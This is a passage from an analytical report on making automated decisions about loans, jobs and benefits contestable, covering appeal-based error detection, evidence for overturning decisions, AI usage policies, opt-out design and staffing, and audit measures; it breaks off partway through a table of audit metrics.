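Pausing a decision during a review is harder when someone is asking for something new. An agency can keep paying an existing benefit, but an employer cannot partly hire an applicant while it reconsiders her. It could hold the vacancy open for a few days or delay rejections until someone has checked the doubtful ones. The Colorado General Assembly did not include a duty to pause decisions in its provisions on human review. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University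 of North Texas, describes asking the state for protection against avoidable harm during a review.

### Appeals as an alarm

The formula counts only the people who appeal, but an appeal can also reveal a fault that affects others. Suppose a data error causes a lender to refuse 100 good applicants every year. If five appeal and win, their appeals reverse 5% of those refusals. But if the fifth appeal also prompts someone to find and fix the error, it could prevent 100 more refusals the following year.

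For this to happen, the deployer has to treat a successful appeal as information about its system. Abiri argues that remedies should "fix both outcomes and rules". Australia's Robodebt officials fixed only the outcomes in the cases they lost at the tribunal.

A single appeal often looks like bad luck, and a pattern appears only when someone examines many appeals together. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a statistical method for finding such patterns. People report bad experiences with a particular system to a shared database. For each group, such as self-employed applicants or women over 50, the method compares the group's share of the reports with its share of everyone the system decided about. It raises an alarm if the first share is too many times the second.

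Suppose 10,000 people apply to a lender, and 1,000 of them are self-employed. The model wrongly refuses 240 of the self-employed and 960 of the other 9,000, so a self-employed applicant is twice as likely as the average applicant to be wrongly refused. If 5% of the wrongly refused people in each group report it, the database receives 12 reports from the self-employed and 48 from everyone else. The self-employed make up 10% of applicants but 20% of reports, and this ratio of 2 matches their actual relative risk.

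The ratio is reliable only if people in different groups are about equally likely to report. If wrongly refused self-employed people were half as likely to report, they would file 6 of 54 reports, or 11%, and the problem would almost disappear from the data. Conversely, if the lender wrongly refused 12% of each group but the self-employed were twice as likely to report it, they would file 18% of the reports, which would falsely suggest that the lender wrongly refused them more often.

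Dai and colleagues deal with this by setting a plausible limit on over-reporting. If a group's share of reports is at least β times its share of the population, and the group files at most b times as many reports per harmful event as the population does, then its risk of harm is at least β/b times the average. For example, a group whose share of reports is 1.75 times its share of the population, and which over-reports by no more than 25%, must have at least 1.4 times the average risk. But b is an assumption, and checking it requires information beyond the reports.

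An administrator who checks the data after every report will eventually see a striking pattern by chance, especially if she is watching many groups. The method therefore uses a stricter threshold that accounts for the repeated checks and the number of groups. In the main test, this kept the probability of ever raising a false alarm to about 10%.

They tested the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. Researchers had already established that young men had a higher risk. The method processed the reports in the order they arrived and tracked 29 groups defined by age and sex. It flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the settings, which would have been between late February and 20 April 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 later, after 241 to 612 reports, partly because the vaccine was not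 authorised for the youngest of them until May.

This result is encouraging, but wrongful refusals are harder to detect. Myocarditis is a medical diagnosis, and health professionals and manufacturers had to report some cases, so the database did not depend entirely on patients. A rejected borrower often cannot tell whether the lender made a mistake. The researchers also looked for myocarditis because they already knew of the risk, although they point out that early case studies could have prompted the same search.

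Detection takes much longer when few people file reports. In the lending example, suppose the administrator wants to know whether the self-employed file more than 1.5 times their expected share of reports. With the faster, approximate version of the test, she would typically need about 760 reports. At 60 reports for every 10,000 applicants, she would have to wait for nearly 127,000 applications. If she monitored 29 groups instead of one, she would need about 1,100 reports. Problems in small groups take longer still to detect, because even a large difference in their risk affects only a small share of all reports.

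The administrator also needs to know who belongs to each group, both among those who report and among everyone else. The vaccine reports did not record race, so the researchers could not test for racial differences. US lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race outside mortgage lending, so a database of refused car loans would also lack this information.

Even a well-run database would miss most wrongful approvals. People appeal when a system wrongly refuses them, but hardly anyone complains about a loan or benefit they should not have received. A lender that adjusted its model only in response to appeals would gradually approve more people, including more who could not repay. To find those errors, it would have to track whether its borrowers repaid.

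## What evidence could overturn a wrong decision?

An appeal has to give the reviewer a reason to change the decision, and a refusal letter rarely contains one. When the lender tells Ruth Adler that existing debt counted against her, she does not learn what figure it used or whether a different figure would have changed the outcome. She recognises the mistake only because she knows she has no debt. If the lender had cited "insufficient credit history", she could not have checked the claim without seeing the history.

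Finding a mistake may not be enough either. If the lender would have refused Ruth anyway, a corrected record won't get her the loan. She has to show that the decision should have gone the other way.

### What would the right decision have been?

Freiesleben and colleagues compare three versions of a decision:

- The *normatively correct* decision matches the fact the lender cares about. If Ruth would repay, it is approval.
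- The *epistemically correct* decision is the one the lender's rule requires given the true facts it asks about. It is approval if p(x) > t, where x is Ruth's true features, p(x) is the true chance that someone with those features repays, and t is the threshold.
- The *actual* decision is approval if p̂(x̃) > t, where x̃ is whatever the lender has on file and p̂ is the model's estimate.

"Normative" refers here to the lender's own aims, whether or not they are morally good, and "epistemic" to what the lender could know. A refusal can be epistemically correct and normatively wrong. If Ruth's score of 0.87 is sound, this happens to 87 of every 100 refused applicants with that score, because they would have repaid. None of them can prove it, because the lender never gives them a loan.

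Freiesleben and colleagues then rank challenges by how much they establish, from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What the person can show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about her | Facts the lender did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is wrong given the facts the lender uses | Wrong feature values, or equally good models that disagree |
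| Somewhere contestability | The system decides wrongly about some case close to hers | Counterfactuals or Anchors, combined with common sense |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some case close to hers | LIME, combined with common sense |

The two lower levels are weak grounds for an appeal, because almost every model makes mistakes somewhere.

### What explanation methods reveal

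The table lists three standard ways to explain a model's output. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to a person's features that would have changed the decision. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for similar cases to estimate whether each feature raises or lowers the score. An Anchor is a set of feature values that almost always leads to the same decision in similar cases, whatever the other features are.

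These methods can expose strange behaviour. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on a German credit dataset and found an applicant whom it refused a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. LIME also indicated that asking for more money helped her. That makes little sense, and the model was poor. It classified 68% of test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct in 70%.

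Even so, the applicant cannot conclude that her own refusal was wrong. Suppose a lender's threshold is 0.50 and an applicant's true chance of repaying is 0.20. The model overestimates it at 0.40, but the lender still correctly refuses her. A very similar applicant has a true chance of 0.26, which the model estimates at 0.52, so the lender approves the loan. The first applicant could learn from a counterfactual how close she came to approval, and she could reasonably object that the lender should treat two such similar people alike. But the lender should have refused them both, because each one's true chance of repaying is below the threshold.

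Anchors have the same weakness. An Anchor might show that a model refuses everyone who has little in their current account and wants a long loan, even people with large savings. The model is probably wrong about some of those savers, but a particular saver still has to prove that it is wrong about her.

### Three kinds of stronger evidence

Ruth's case can illustrate all three kinds of evidence that reach the upper levels. The model estimates her chance of repaying at 0.87, and the lender requires more than 0.90.

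The first is disagreement between equally good models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, so the same data and procedure can produce many models with similar accuracy. Suppose the lender trains 100 of them, and 35 approve Ruth while 65 refuse her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 35 models are wrong about her, so a model drawn at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove this bound in general, assuming that her data are accurate and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it chose.

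This disagreement shows that Ruth's result depended partly on luck, which is a good reason for a careful review but a weaker one for automatic reversal. It does not mean that her refusal has a 35% chance of being wrong. If refusal is correct, the lender's model is one of the 65 that got her case right. Agreement would also prove little, since all 100 models would use the same false entry from the credit bureau.

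The second kind is a wrong feature value. Ruth proves that she paid off the loan, the lender corrects the record, and the model now gives 0.93. This is the strongest of the three in practice, because the lender can uphold the refusal only by doubting its own model. But if the correction had raised the estimate only to 0.89, Ruth would have had no case under the lender's rule, even though she was right about the record. To find out in advance whether a correction would change the outcome, she needs to see the values on file and test how changing them affects the estimate. Freiesleben and colleagues call this "what-if" access.

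The third kind is a fact the lender never considered. Suppose instead that the old loan was open and 0.87 was a sound estimate, but Ruth has a signed contract for a year's work that the application form did not ask about. Her odds of repaying are 0.87 to 0.13, or about 6.7 to 1, and the threshold is 9 to 1, so the contract has to raise her odds by a factor of about 1.35. If 60% of otherwise similar applicants who repay have such a contract, and 40% of those who default do, the factor is 1.5 and her chance of repaying rises to 0.91. An applicant who started at 0.60 would need evidence that raised her odds sixfold.

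Lenders seldom have such figures for a new kind of evidence, so Ruth would have to persuade a reviewer that the contract matters. The reviewer should also remember that applicants send in only the facts that help them.

Freiesleben and colleagues defend this kind of evidence with a proof that extra information does not increase an ideal model's mistakes, on average. But the proof assumes that wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals are equally bad, which fits a threshold of 0.50. With a threshold of 0.90, extra information cannot raise the lender's expected losses from mistakes, but it could increase the number of wrongful refusals.

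Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence, since Article 22 lets them express their point of view and contest a decision. The argument is easiest to accept for wrong data and new facts. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling allows for what-if explanations, but this is far from requiring a lender to train 100 models. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge the cost, but question whether organisations that cannot support a challenge should automate the decision.

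### When a counterfactual is enough

Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactuals, partly because they require only enough evidence to justify a review. Their best example is discrimination. If a rejected applicant learns that she would have got an interview had she been white, with everything else the same, she has strong grounds to object. She doesn't need to prove she would have been good at the job, because the employer should not have used her race either way. This is compatible with the more pessimistic view of Freiesleben and colleagues, who deliberately leave discrimination aside and consider only whether a decision is accurate.

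Other discrimination cases need more than a counterfactual. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for service jobs with employers that used personality tests. A counterfactual could show that a better test score would have got him an interview. He would still have to show that his condition lowered the score and was not relevant to the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support his case that it was not relevant, but another applicant might not.

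The main difficulty is getting the right counterfactual. Many can be true of the same decision, and an employer can choose one that doesn't suggest discrimination, such as "you would have got the job with a PhD". Changing only an applicant's race or only her sex might make no difference, while changing both would get her an interview. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations of changes to check.

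Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find false data. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. She would discover the mistake only if the explanation mentioned that ratio, whereas showing her the file would reveal it.

Sometimes the data are correct but the model's pattern does not fit the person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a man is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain less iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. To use the counterfactual, he has to understand why diet matters to the prediction and why his illness changes that. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people ask a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the system.

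### Rerunning a decision

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes a legal right based on a similar idea. For 30 days after an adverse decision, a person could resubmit her application up to 50 times with changes she chooses. The organisation would have to use the version of the model that made the decision and return a score, its margin of uncertainty and her rank among applicants. It would not have to reveal how the model works. If it had not kept that version, the reviewer would start with a presumption in the applicant's favour.

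Any of these results would give her grounds for appeal:

- A change that should not matter reverses the outcome.
- It moves her rank by more than 15 percentile points.
- It moves her rank by more than 5 points when she is already near the threshold.
- At least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination.

The organisation would then have to justify the difference, and a reviewer would decide whether the justification was good enough.

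In Stewart's example, Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, scores 0.42 in a screening test that requires 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. This suggests age discrimination, but the score might have changed by chance, as scores for identical CVs did in Privacy International's tests. Maria should therefore submit both versions several times and compare the averages. Stewart set the 15-point limit above the normal variation of 2 to 5 points in informal testing, but the rule about reversed outcomes doesn't allow for that variation.

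The limit of 50 queries is meant to stop people from copying the model or learning to trick it. It should work for a complex model, but not for a simple one that returns exact scores. If a model just adds up 20 weighted numbers, 21 well-chosen queries are enough to work out the formula. A lender could round the scores, though this would also hide small effects from applicants. Stewart also proposes a limit of ten queries a month across all of a person's applications, which seems to conflict with allowing 50 queries in 30 days.

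For fraud detection, where open testing could help criminals, only licensed representatives would have access. Organisations might cheat by making a model behave better when it detects a test, as some carmakers did with emissions. Stewart proposes that regulators run unannounced tests and penalise any difference between test results and real decisions.

Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025. Among resolved cases, challengers succeeded in 101 of 109 when they had some evidence about how the system behaved, and in 1 of 11 when they had none. As Stewart acknowledges, this does not show that access to evidence caused the success, because lawyers avoid cases they cannot prove and challengers with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence. One person classified all the cases, and some totals differ between the main text and the appendix. In borderline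 cases, challengers who could make a specific, testable claim were counted as having partial access, which also favours the result.

### When no action can change the result

Recourse, or getting a better decision next time, requires different information. A program searches for the easiest change the applicant could make that would turn a refusal into an approval. Applicants cannot get younger, for instance, and anyone who builds two more years of account history will also be two years older.

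Sometimes no such change exists. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, developed a way to prove this. Their method lists every combination of features that a person could reach and runs the model on each. If the model refuses them all, her prediction is fixed. They tested three kinds of model on three credit datasets and found fixed predictions for these shares of the refused applicants:

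| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

Logistic regression adds up weighted features, while XGBoost and random forests combine many decision trees. On the home equity data, XGBoost and the random forest were about equally accurate, so a lender could have chosen XGBoost and left fewer people without recourse. On the third dataset, the random forest left far fewer people without recourse, so a lender has to test its own models. The percentages come from research datasets and account only for limits that apply to everyone, so real applicants with less money or time could have fewer options.

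Standard tools can hide the problem by recommending changes that people cannot make. On the home equity data, a popular program called DiCE gave impossible advice to 42% of the applicants refused by XGBoost. Kothari and colleagues say this happened because DiCE could not enforce limits that link several features, such as age and account history.

A fixed prediction can be correct, since some of these applicants would have defaulted. But advice on how to improve doesn't help those who would have repaid, so they can only contest the decision.

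Checking applicants one at a time can also miss people who have not applied yet. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches instead for whole groups that a model will always refuse. On two credit datasets, checking only the training data led to the wrong conclusion that everyone had recourse in 12% and 37% of the groups tested. The method needs only the model and a description of the population, so an outsider can use it without private data. However, it works only for models that add up weighted features.

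Lawless and colleagues applied it to a Pennsylvania scoring system that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. It found two groups, defined by age and sex, that could never qualify as low risk. One was men aged 21 to 25, whose age and sex alone gave them too many points, regardless of their criminal histories.

Language models that write refusal letters can also mislead applicants by leaving out reasons. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the limit and owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. A language model explained the refusal by citing only the assets. The explanation was true, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, the agency would refuse it again because of the home.

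Arunkumar tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance and student aid. When a refusal had several reasons, the strongest commercial models cited enough of them in 92% to 99% of cases that changing the cited facts could reverse the refusal. The smallest models did so in 23% to 70% of cases. When there were at least four separate reasons, even the strongest models averaged only 84%. The test was lenient, because an explanation passed if any change to the facts it mentioned could reverse the refusal, even a change it did not suggest. Asking the models for every reason improved the results of all the weaker ones.

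The same problem affects appeals. If the agency had overstated the family's assets, proving the error would not overturn the refusal as long as the family still owned the home. People need the full list of reasons to tell whether a mistake is worth contesting.

### When the rule itself is wrong

Holding an organisation to its own rule, as in the cases so far, does not help a 22-year-old man in Pennsylvania who thinks the state should not give him points for his age and sex. The record is accurate and the formula worked as intended, so a reviewer who can only apply the formula has nothing to correct. Australia's Robodebt scheme had a similar fault, because its software could average incomes correctly and still produce false debts.

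People can still contest such a rule, but they need evidence about its effects on everyone. They might show that it treats one group much worse without a good reason, or that it measures the wrong thing. Huang and Grote mention a health system that used patients' past costs to estimate their medical needs, although the two can differ. They also argue that developers and decision-makers should have to prove that a model is reliable, whereas a person contesting a decision about herself has to find the error. The challenge also needs to reach someone who can change the rule, such as a regulator or a court whose ruling binds the organisation in other cases.

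Ruth could contest her lender's threshold by asking for evidence that the lender loses nine times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. If the true ratio were six to one, the lender would break even at about 0.86, and her original estimate of 0.87 would have been high enough.

Ruth could also argue that the lender should count what an applicant loses when wrongly refused. Suppose the lender earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 9 on a default, and a repaid loan is worth another 2 units to the borrower. Ignoring the borrower's own losses from a default, the break-even probability of repayment falls from 0.90 to 0.75. The lender could reply that, as a business, it has no duty to include her gains. They would then disagree about whose losses the rule should count, and more evidence about Ruth would not settle that.

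## How can developers build systems that people can refuse?

Much of the evidence that could overturn a denial exists only if developers designed the system to keep it. If the lender's software overwrites old scores, nobody can rerun Ruth Adler's application. A loan officer who wants to let her opt out also can't do so if the software has no setting for it.

Up to three organisations make these design choices. Suppose a developer trains a general language model, a smaller company builds a loan-assessment product on it, and Ruth's lender buys the product. The developer can set terms for its customers and train the model to behave in certain ways, but it does not know who Ruth is or whether anyone at the lender read her file. The product's maker can add an opt-out button, but it cannot provide the credit officer who should decide the case when someone presses it. The lender employs that officer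 and decides what she may approve. But it cannot consult a record the product never kept, or rerun a version of the model the developer has withdrawn.

### Usage policies for general models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tell their customers to involve a person in high-stakes decisions. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) have banned "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The areas include employment, housing, credit, insurance and essential government services. The previous version, *Usage policies* (2025), used the word "decisions" instead of "actions". The new wording also covers steps such as submissions and transactions, which matters because models can now carry out whole tasks themselves.

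Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets rules for AI recommendations in 11 areas, including credit, hiring, housing and public benefits. Before a customer acts on one, someone with training or experience in the field must "meaningfully review" it and have the authority to change it. The customer must also clearly tell the person affected that AI produced the recommendation.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
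|---|---|---|---|
| Date of current version | 20 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 | 17 December 2024 |
| What a person must do | Review the action | Meaningfully review the recommendation, with authority to change it | Supervise decisions that materially harm someone's rights |
| Must the customer tell affected people about the AI? | No | Yes | No |
| Must the customer offer them an opt-out or appeal? | No | No | No |

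Anthropic's *Usage Policy update* (2025) said that the high-risk requirements applied only when consumers saw the model's output, so a lender that used Claude internally could have ignored them. The requirements now cover anyone who uses Claude to make such a recommendation, although Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of that year's changes as clarifications.

Some gaps remain. Anthropic exempts summaries and analysis that are not the final recommendation, but a summary of Ruth's accounts that omits her biggest contract could still determine the outcome of her case. It also exempts fixed formulas that leave the model no judgement about the individual, so a new scheme like Robodebt might not need a reviewer. And Anthropic does not specify when the customer must tell people about the AI, so the lender could first tell Ruth in the refusal letter, when it is too late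 for her to opt out.

Under another, more sensible exemption, customers can skip the review when they pay an insurance claim, approve care that a clinician has ordered, or grant someone a healthcare service or public benefit, as long as the outcome is wholly favourable. If an agency grants 80% of 50,000 claims in full, its staff have to review only the other 10,000. The exemption does not cover loans, jobs or housing. For jobs and housing, this may be because accepting one applicant often means refusing another.

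Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the loosest of the three because it requires only "human supervision", which it does not define. Google may also make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. OpenAI can grant exceptions to approved partners, and Anthropic can adapt its restrictions for some government customers. Benefit claimants, who have the least choice about which organisation decides their case, could therefore have less protection than the standard policies provide.

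### How do the companies enforce these policies?

Anthropic monitors use of its products and can warn customers, slow or limit their access, or close their accounts. OpenAI can also withdraw access or impose other penalties. Google notifies customers of confirmed violations and may restrict their accounts for repeated ones. Its help page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, gives examples of the misuse Google looks for, such as fraud and attempts to get around safety protections, but does not mention high-stakes decisions.

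The policies state the companies' powers, but none reports how often a company has penalised a customer for automating refusals, so they are poor evidence that reviews take place.

Violations are also hard to detect. The developer of the general model may see Ruth's data go in and a recommendation come out, but any human review happens later, at the lender. If the lender requests a refusal letter two seconds later, the developer has a strong clue that nobody reviewed the case. If the request comes the next day, the developer can't tell whether an officer spent 20 minutes on the file or just clicked "approve".

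OpenAI and Google let customers appeal against penalties, but their policies give Ruth no way to appeal against the lender's decision. Anthropic accepts reports of inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs by email. Ruth would have to know that Claude was involved to send one, and her lender does not have to name the model.

Even full compliance would not let her refuse the system. A meaningful human review could also take her case outside Article 22 of the GDPR, in which case she could no longer use that article to demand a review.

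### Rules for the models themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's are in the Model Spec. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Anthropic's are in a document it calls Claude's constitution.

Anthropic's usage policy has the clearest rule about disclosing that a chatbot is an AI. Chatbots that deal directly with the public must disclose this at the start of each session or in the product's interface. Someone who objects to an AI interviewer will at least know she is talking to one. The rule doesn't help a person whose file a model reads in the background, so she depends on the separate duty to tell people about AI recommendations.

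Other rules offer users a limited form of exit by helping them go elsewhere. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution instructed Claude to tell users what it could not help with, even if it did not explain why, so that they could look for help elsewhere. Businesses that built products on Claude could not switch this off. In August, OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Suppose a benefit agency's chatbot can discuss only housing payments. If it makes this clear, a claimant with a question about disability benefits can call the office instead of rephrasing her question for half an hour, though this helps only if someone answers the phone.

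Non-users get less specific protection. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that one of the Model Spec's five values is care, which includes attention to the circumstances of those affected. But the Spec's chain of command, which settles whose instructions take priority, consists of OpenAI, developers and users, so it leaves out Ruth, though it may include her loan officer.

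Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that the October revision also lets users explicitly override the principle of controlling side effects. He regrets the change but notes that it may make little practical difference. It would matter little to Ruth anyway, because the lender's refusal of her loan is intentional, not a side effect.

Both companies admit that their models do not always follow these rules. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". A product maker that relies on such a rule therefore has to test whether its own product follows it.

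### What should a decision product include?

If the product had been designed so that people could refuse it, Ruth would have learned before entering any financial details that a model would assess her and that she could choose a credit officer instead. The form would have shown both choices on the same screen, each with its current waiting time.

If she chose the officer, the product would put her application in a queue that the scoring software could not change. Anthropic already requires this kind of independence when Claude controls dangerous machinery, where the equipment, or a controller that does not depend on the model, must enforce limits such as speed and force. Anthropic has no similar rule for opt-outs, but a product maker could have the system compare the list of people who opted out with the list of people the model scored every night. Any name on both lists would mean the opt-out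 had failed. The maker could also keep the product from starting until the lender had named the staff responsible for the queue.

If Ruth accepted the model, the product would store the data used, the model version, the threshold and the result. Products built on general language models also need to store the full instructions and the output, because the developer may retire the language model version before Ruth appeals. The product's maker could negotiate for access to old versions until the appeal deadline. Storing this record creates a privacy risk, so the lender should delete it once nobody can need it for a challenge.

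The product could send approvals immediately but hold refusals as drafts for three working days. Ruth would see the entry about her old loan, send proof that she had repaid it, and probably get the money within the week the van's seller was willing to wait. She would not have to spend 600 euros hiring a van.

The draft would have to give usable reasons. In a comment on Colorado's rules published on Contestability, Kerry Thornhill contrasts telling a job applicant that the employer considered "employment information" with telling her that it recorded four months of relevant experience against a requirement of twelve. The second reason lets her say that the record is wrong, that the employer misapplied its rule, or that the employer drew the wrong conclusion. A good objection form would offer all three options, since each needs a different response. Thornhill also asks for records, made at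 the time, of what the reviewer considered, which would make it harder for an employer to invent a careful review after someone complains.

Finally, the product would keep a list of everyone who received Ruth's score. When the credit bureau or the lender corrected her record, the product would notify them all and reopen any refusal based on the mistake. Article 19 of the GDPR already requires organisations to pass corrections on to recipients, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, but it doesn't require anyone to reopen refusals.

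### The framework of Alfrink and colleagues

Kars Alfrink, Ianus Keller and colleagues proposed a broader framework in *Contestable AI by Design* (2022). They reviewed earlier research and identified five features of a contestable system:

- built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour;
- interactive control over automated decisions;
- explanations of how the system behaves;
- ways to request human review and intervention;
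- tools that let affected people or third parties scrutinise the system.

The three-day hold is a built-in safeguard, and the objection form is a way to request intervention. The stored record supports explanations and outside scrutiny. Ruth would also need a way to opt out before the decision and a way for corrections to be passed on, but the framework has no separate heading for either.

Alfrink and colleagues also list six practices for the organisations that build and run a system. They include quality checks before and after deployment, oversight by third parties, and an "agonistic" approach to development, which treats disagreement as useful and gives people with opposing interests a say. If Ruth thinks the lender's threshold should take account of what borrowers lose from a wrongful refusal, she needs a say in how the lender sets it, which no button can give her. The framework comes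 from a review of research, so it helps designers decide what to build but does not show how many wrongful decisions each feature would prevent.

### How many people does an opt-out need?

Suppose a deployer receives 200,000 applications a year, and a person takes 15 minutes to decide each case by the alternative route. If 5% of applicants opt out, the deployer needs 2,500 hours of human work a year. The table is based on a full-time employee working 1,667 hours a year.

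| Share who opt out | Cases | Hours | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 500 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 2,500 | 1.5 |
| 22% | 44,000 | 11,000 | 6.6 |
| 100% | 200,000 | 50,000 | 30 |

If the deployer plans for 1% of people to opt out and 5% do, its staff can decide only 2,000 of the 10,000 cases in the first year. The wait grows by four weeks for every week the opt-out is open, so someone who opts out at the end of the tenth week will wait 40 weeks. The staff could keep up only by spending three minutes on each case instead of 15, which would make the human decision much less useful.

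A correct annual forecast may not be enough either. Suppose the deployer hires enough staff to decide 10,000 cases a year at an even pace, but half the cases arrive in two months. The staff can decide about 1,670 in that time, so about 3,330 people are still waiting at the end of it, and the last of them will wait another four months.

Forecasts of uptake can be wrong. The 22% in the table is the share who chose a human in Jabarian and Henkel's interview experiment, and the share could be quite different for loans or benefits. A deployer could start with a small group of applicants, measure how many choose a human, and train other staff to help at busy times. The product could also stop sending automated refusals whenever the human queue exceeded a set limit, such as five working days. The deployer would then lose some of the benefit of automation until it shortened the queue, which gives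 it a reason to hire enough people.

### Friction and delay

A deployer that planned for 1% of people to opt out can also keep the rate that low by making the opt-out hard to find or use. It could replace the button with a form to print and post, or ask people to explain why they object. Fewer people would opt out, and the deployer could tell its regulator that hardly anyone wanted to.

Research on cookie banners suggests that small design changes can have a large effect on whether people refuse. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens, Ilaria Liccardi and colleagues found that moving the "reject" option off a banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The experiment had only 40 participants, and people probably think harder about a loan than about cookies. But this was the effect of just one extra step, and some opt-outs require several.

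Delay can discourage people from refusing just as effectively. If applicants compete for one apartment or job, the deployer can keep the slower human route from putting anyone at a disadvantage by choosing no one until both routes have finished. This delays everybody, so it is practical only when the human route is already fairly quick. A lender with enough money for all its good applicants doesn't need to make anyone wait, because they aren't competing with each other.

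### When refusal counts against people

An opt-out can also fail because of what the deployer infers from it. The legal scholar Scott Peppet described this problem in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011). If people can easily prove something good about themselves, those with the best news will do so, and observers will wonder what the rest are hiding. The next-best group then has a reason to disclose too, and this continues until anyone who stays silent seems to be hiding something bad.

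Suppose a lender sets interest rates according to each applicant's chance of repaying. Applicants belong to five groups of equal size, with chances of 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 75%. If everyone refuses to be scored, the lender charges them all the rate for an 85% chance, the average. The top two groups can get a better rate by accepting a score. The average among those who still refuse falls to 80%, so the 85% group also accepts. That lowers the average to 77.5%, and the 80% group follows. Only the bottom group still refuses, and the lender treats refusal as a sign of a 75% chance.

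Now suppose one in ten people in every group refuses on principle, whatever it costs. The average chance of repaying among those who refuse then settles at about 79%. A person with a 95% chance of repaying who objects to automated scoring pays a much riskier borrower's rate every month, even though there is no formal charge for refusing.

In practice, unravelling is likely to be less complete, because it requires people to know roughly how they would score. Ruth, for example, does not know about the false entry in her file. But a lender that notices a weak pattern among people who opt out may still use it, especially if a model finds the pattern automatically.

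The simplest protection is to keep an applicant's decision to opt out hidden from any model or officer judging the application. Officers may still guess it if every case in their queue is an opt-out. The deployer could add cases chosen at random, but with 10,000 opt-outs it would need another 10,000 cases before an officer's guess was no better than a coin toss, which would double the work to 5,000 hours. It would take less extra work to give the same officers other cases that already need a person, such as applications with missing documents. The deployer should also ban using a refusal in later decisions, such as whether to raise someone's credit limit.

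### Cost, gaming and trade secrets

If an officer's time costs 40 euros an hour, the 2,500 hours come to 100,000 euros a year, or 50 cents per applicant. The deployer still avoids 95% of the human work it would need without automation. Businesses may still object that this is too expensive. Software, training and record-keeping cost extra, and these costs weigh more heavily on a landlord with 50 applicants than on a bank with 200,000. Small deployers could share a team of reviewers or buy the service from the product's maker. Even so, the cost is hard to justify where little is at stake, or where officers make more mistakes than the system about the people who choose a human decision.

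Applicants may also game the opt-out. Those who expect a poor score may use it in the hope of finding a lenient officer, and people committing fraud may use it to avoid detection. A lender can limit this by applying the same lending criteria on both routes, allowing only one route per application, and still requiring applicants who opt out to prove their identity and income. These measures cannot stop applicants from choosing the route that suits them, but the opt-out is partly meant to allow that. People with irregular incomes, for example, are right to avoid a model that judges them badly.

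Trade secrecy is a weaker objection, because most of these features, such as an opt-out button, a staffed queue or a three-day hold, reveal nothing about how the model works. Ruth can also check her own data without seeing the formula. The detailed record is more sensitive, but the lender can limit access to reviewers, regulators and courts. Similarly, the Dun & Bradstreet ruling allows a court to examine a disputed secret before deciding what the customer may see.

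Abiri distinguishes secrecy that a company chooses from opacity that comes from a model's complexity. Where nobody can explain individual decisions, he suggests substitutes such as published principles for the whole system, short letters of reasons and a predictable review. Published principles could help Ruth judge whether the lender's approach is reasonable, but they would not tell her about the closed loan. A product maker can still show her the entry for that loan even if it cannot explain its model.

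## How can an auditor tell whether refusal is real?

A lender could provide an opt-out button, a separate queue for human review and an objection form, and still leave Ruth Adler no better off. The button might be hard to find, the queue might take two months, and the officers might mark down anyone who opts out. An auditor can check for all of these problems, but much of the evidence is in the lender's records.

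### What to measure

The first six measures in the table test the four conditions of meaningful refusal, and the last two test appeals.

| Measure | What to record | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the offer | Share of applicants who know, just after applying, that they could have refused | Applicants, through a survey |
| Effort | Steps, minutes and documents needed to refuse | Anyone who can open the form |
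| Completion | Share of people who start a refusal and get it accepted | Deployer or product maker |
| Waiting time | Days from the request to a decision | Deployer |
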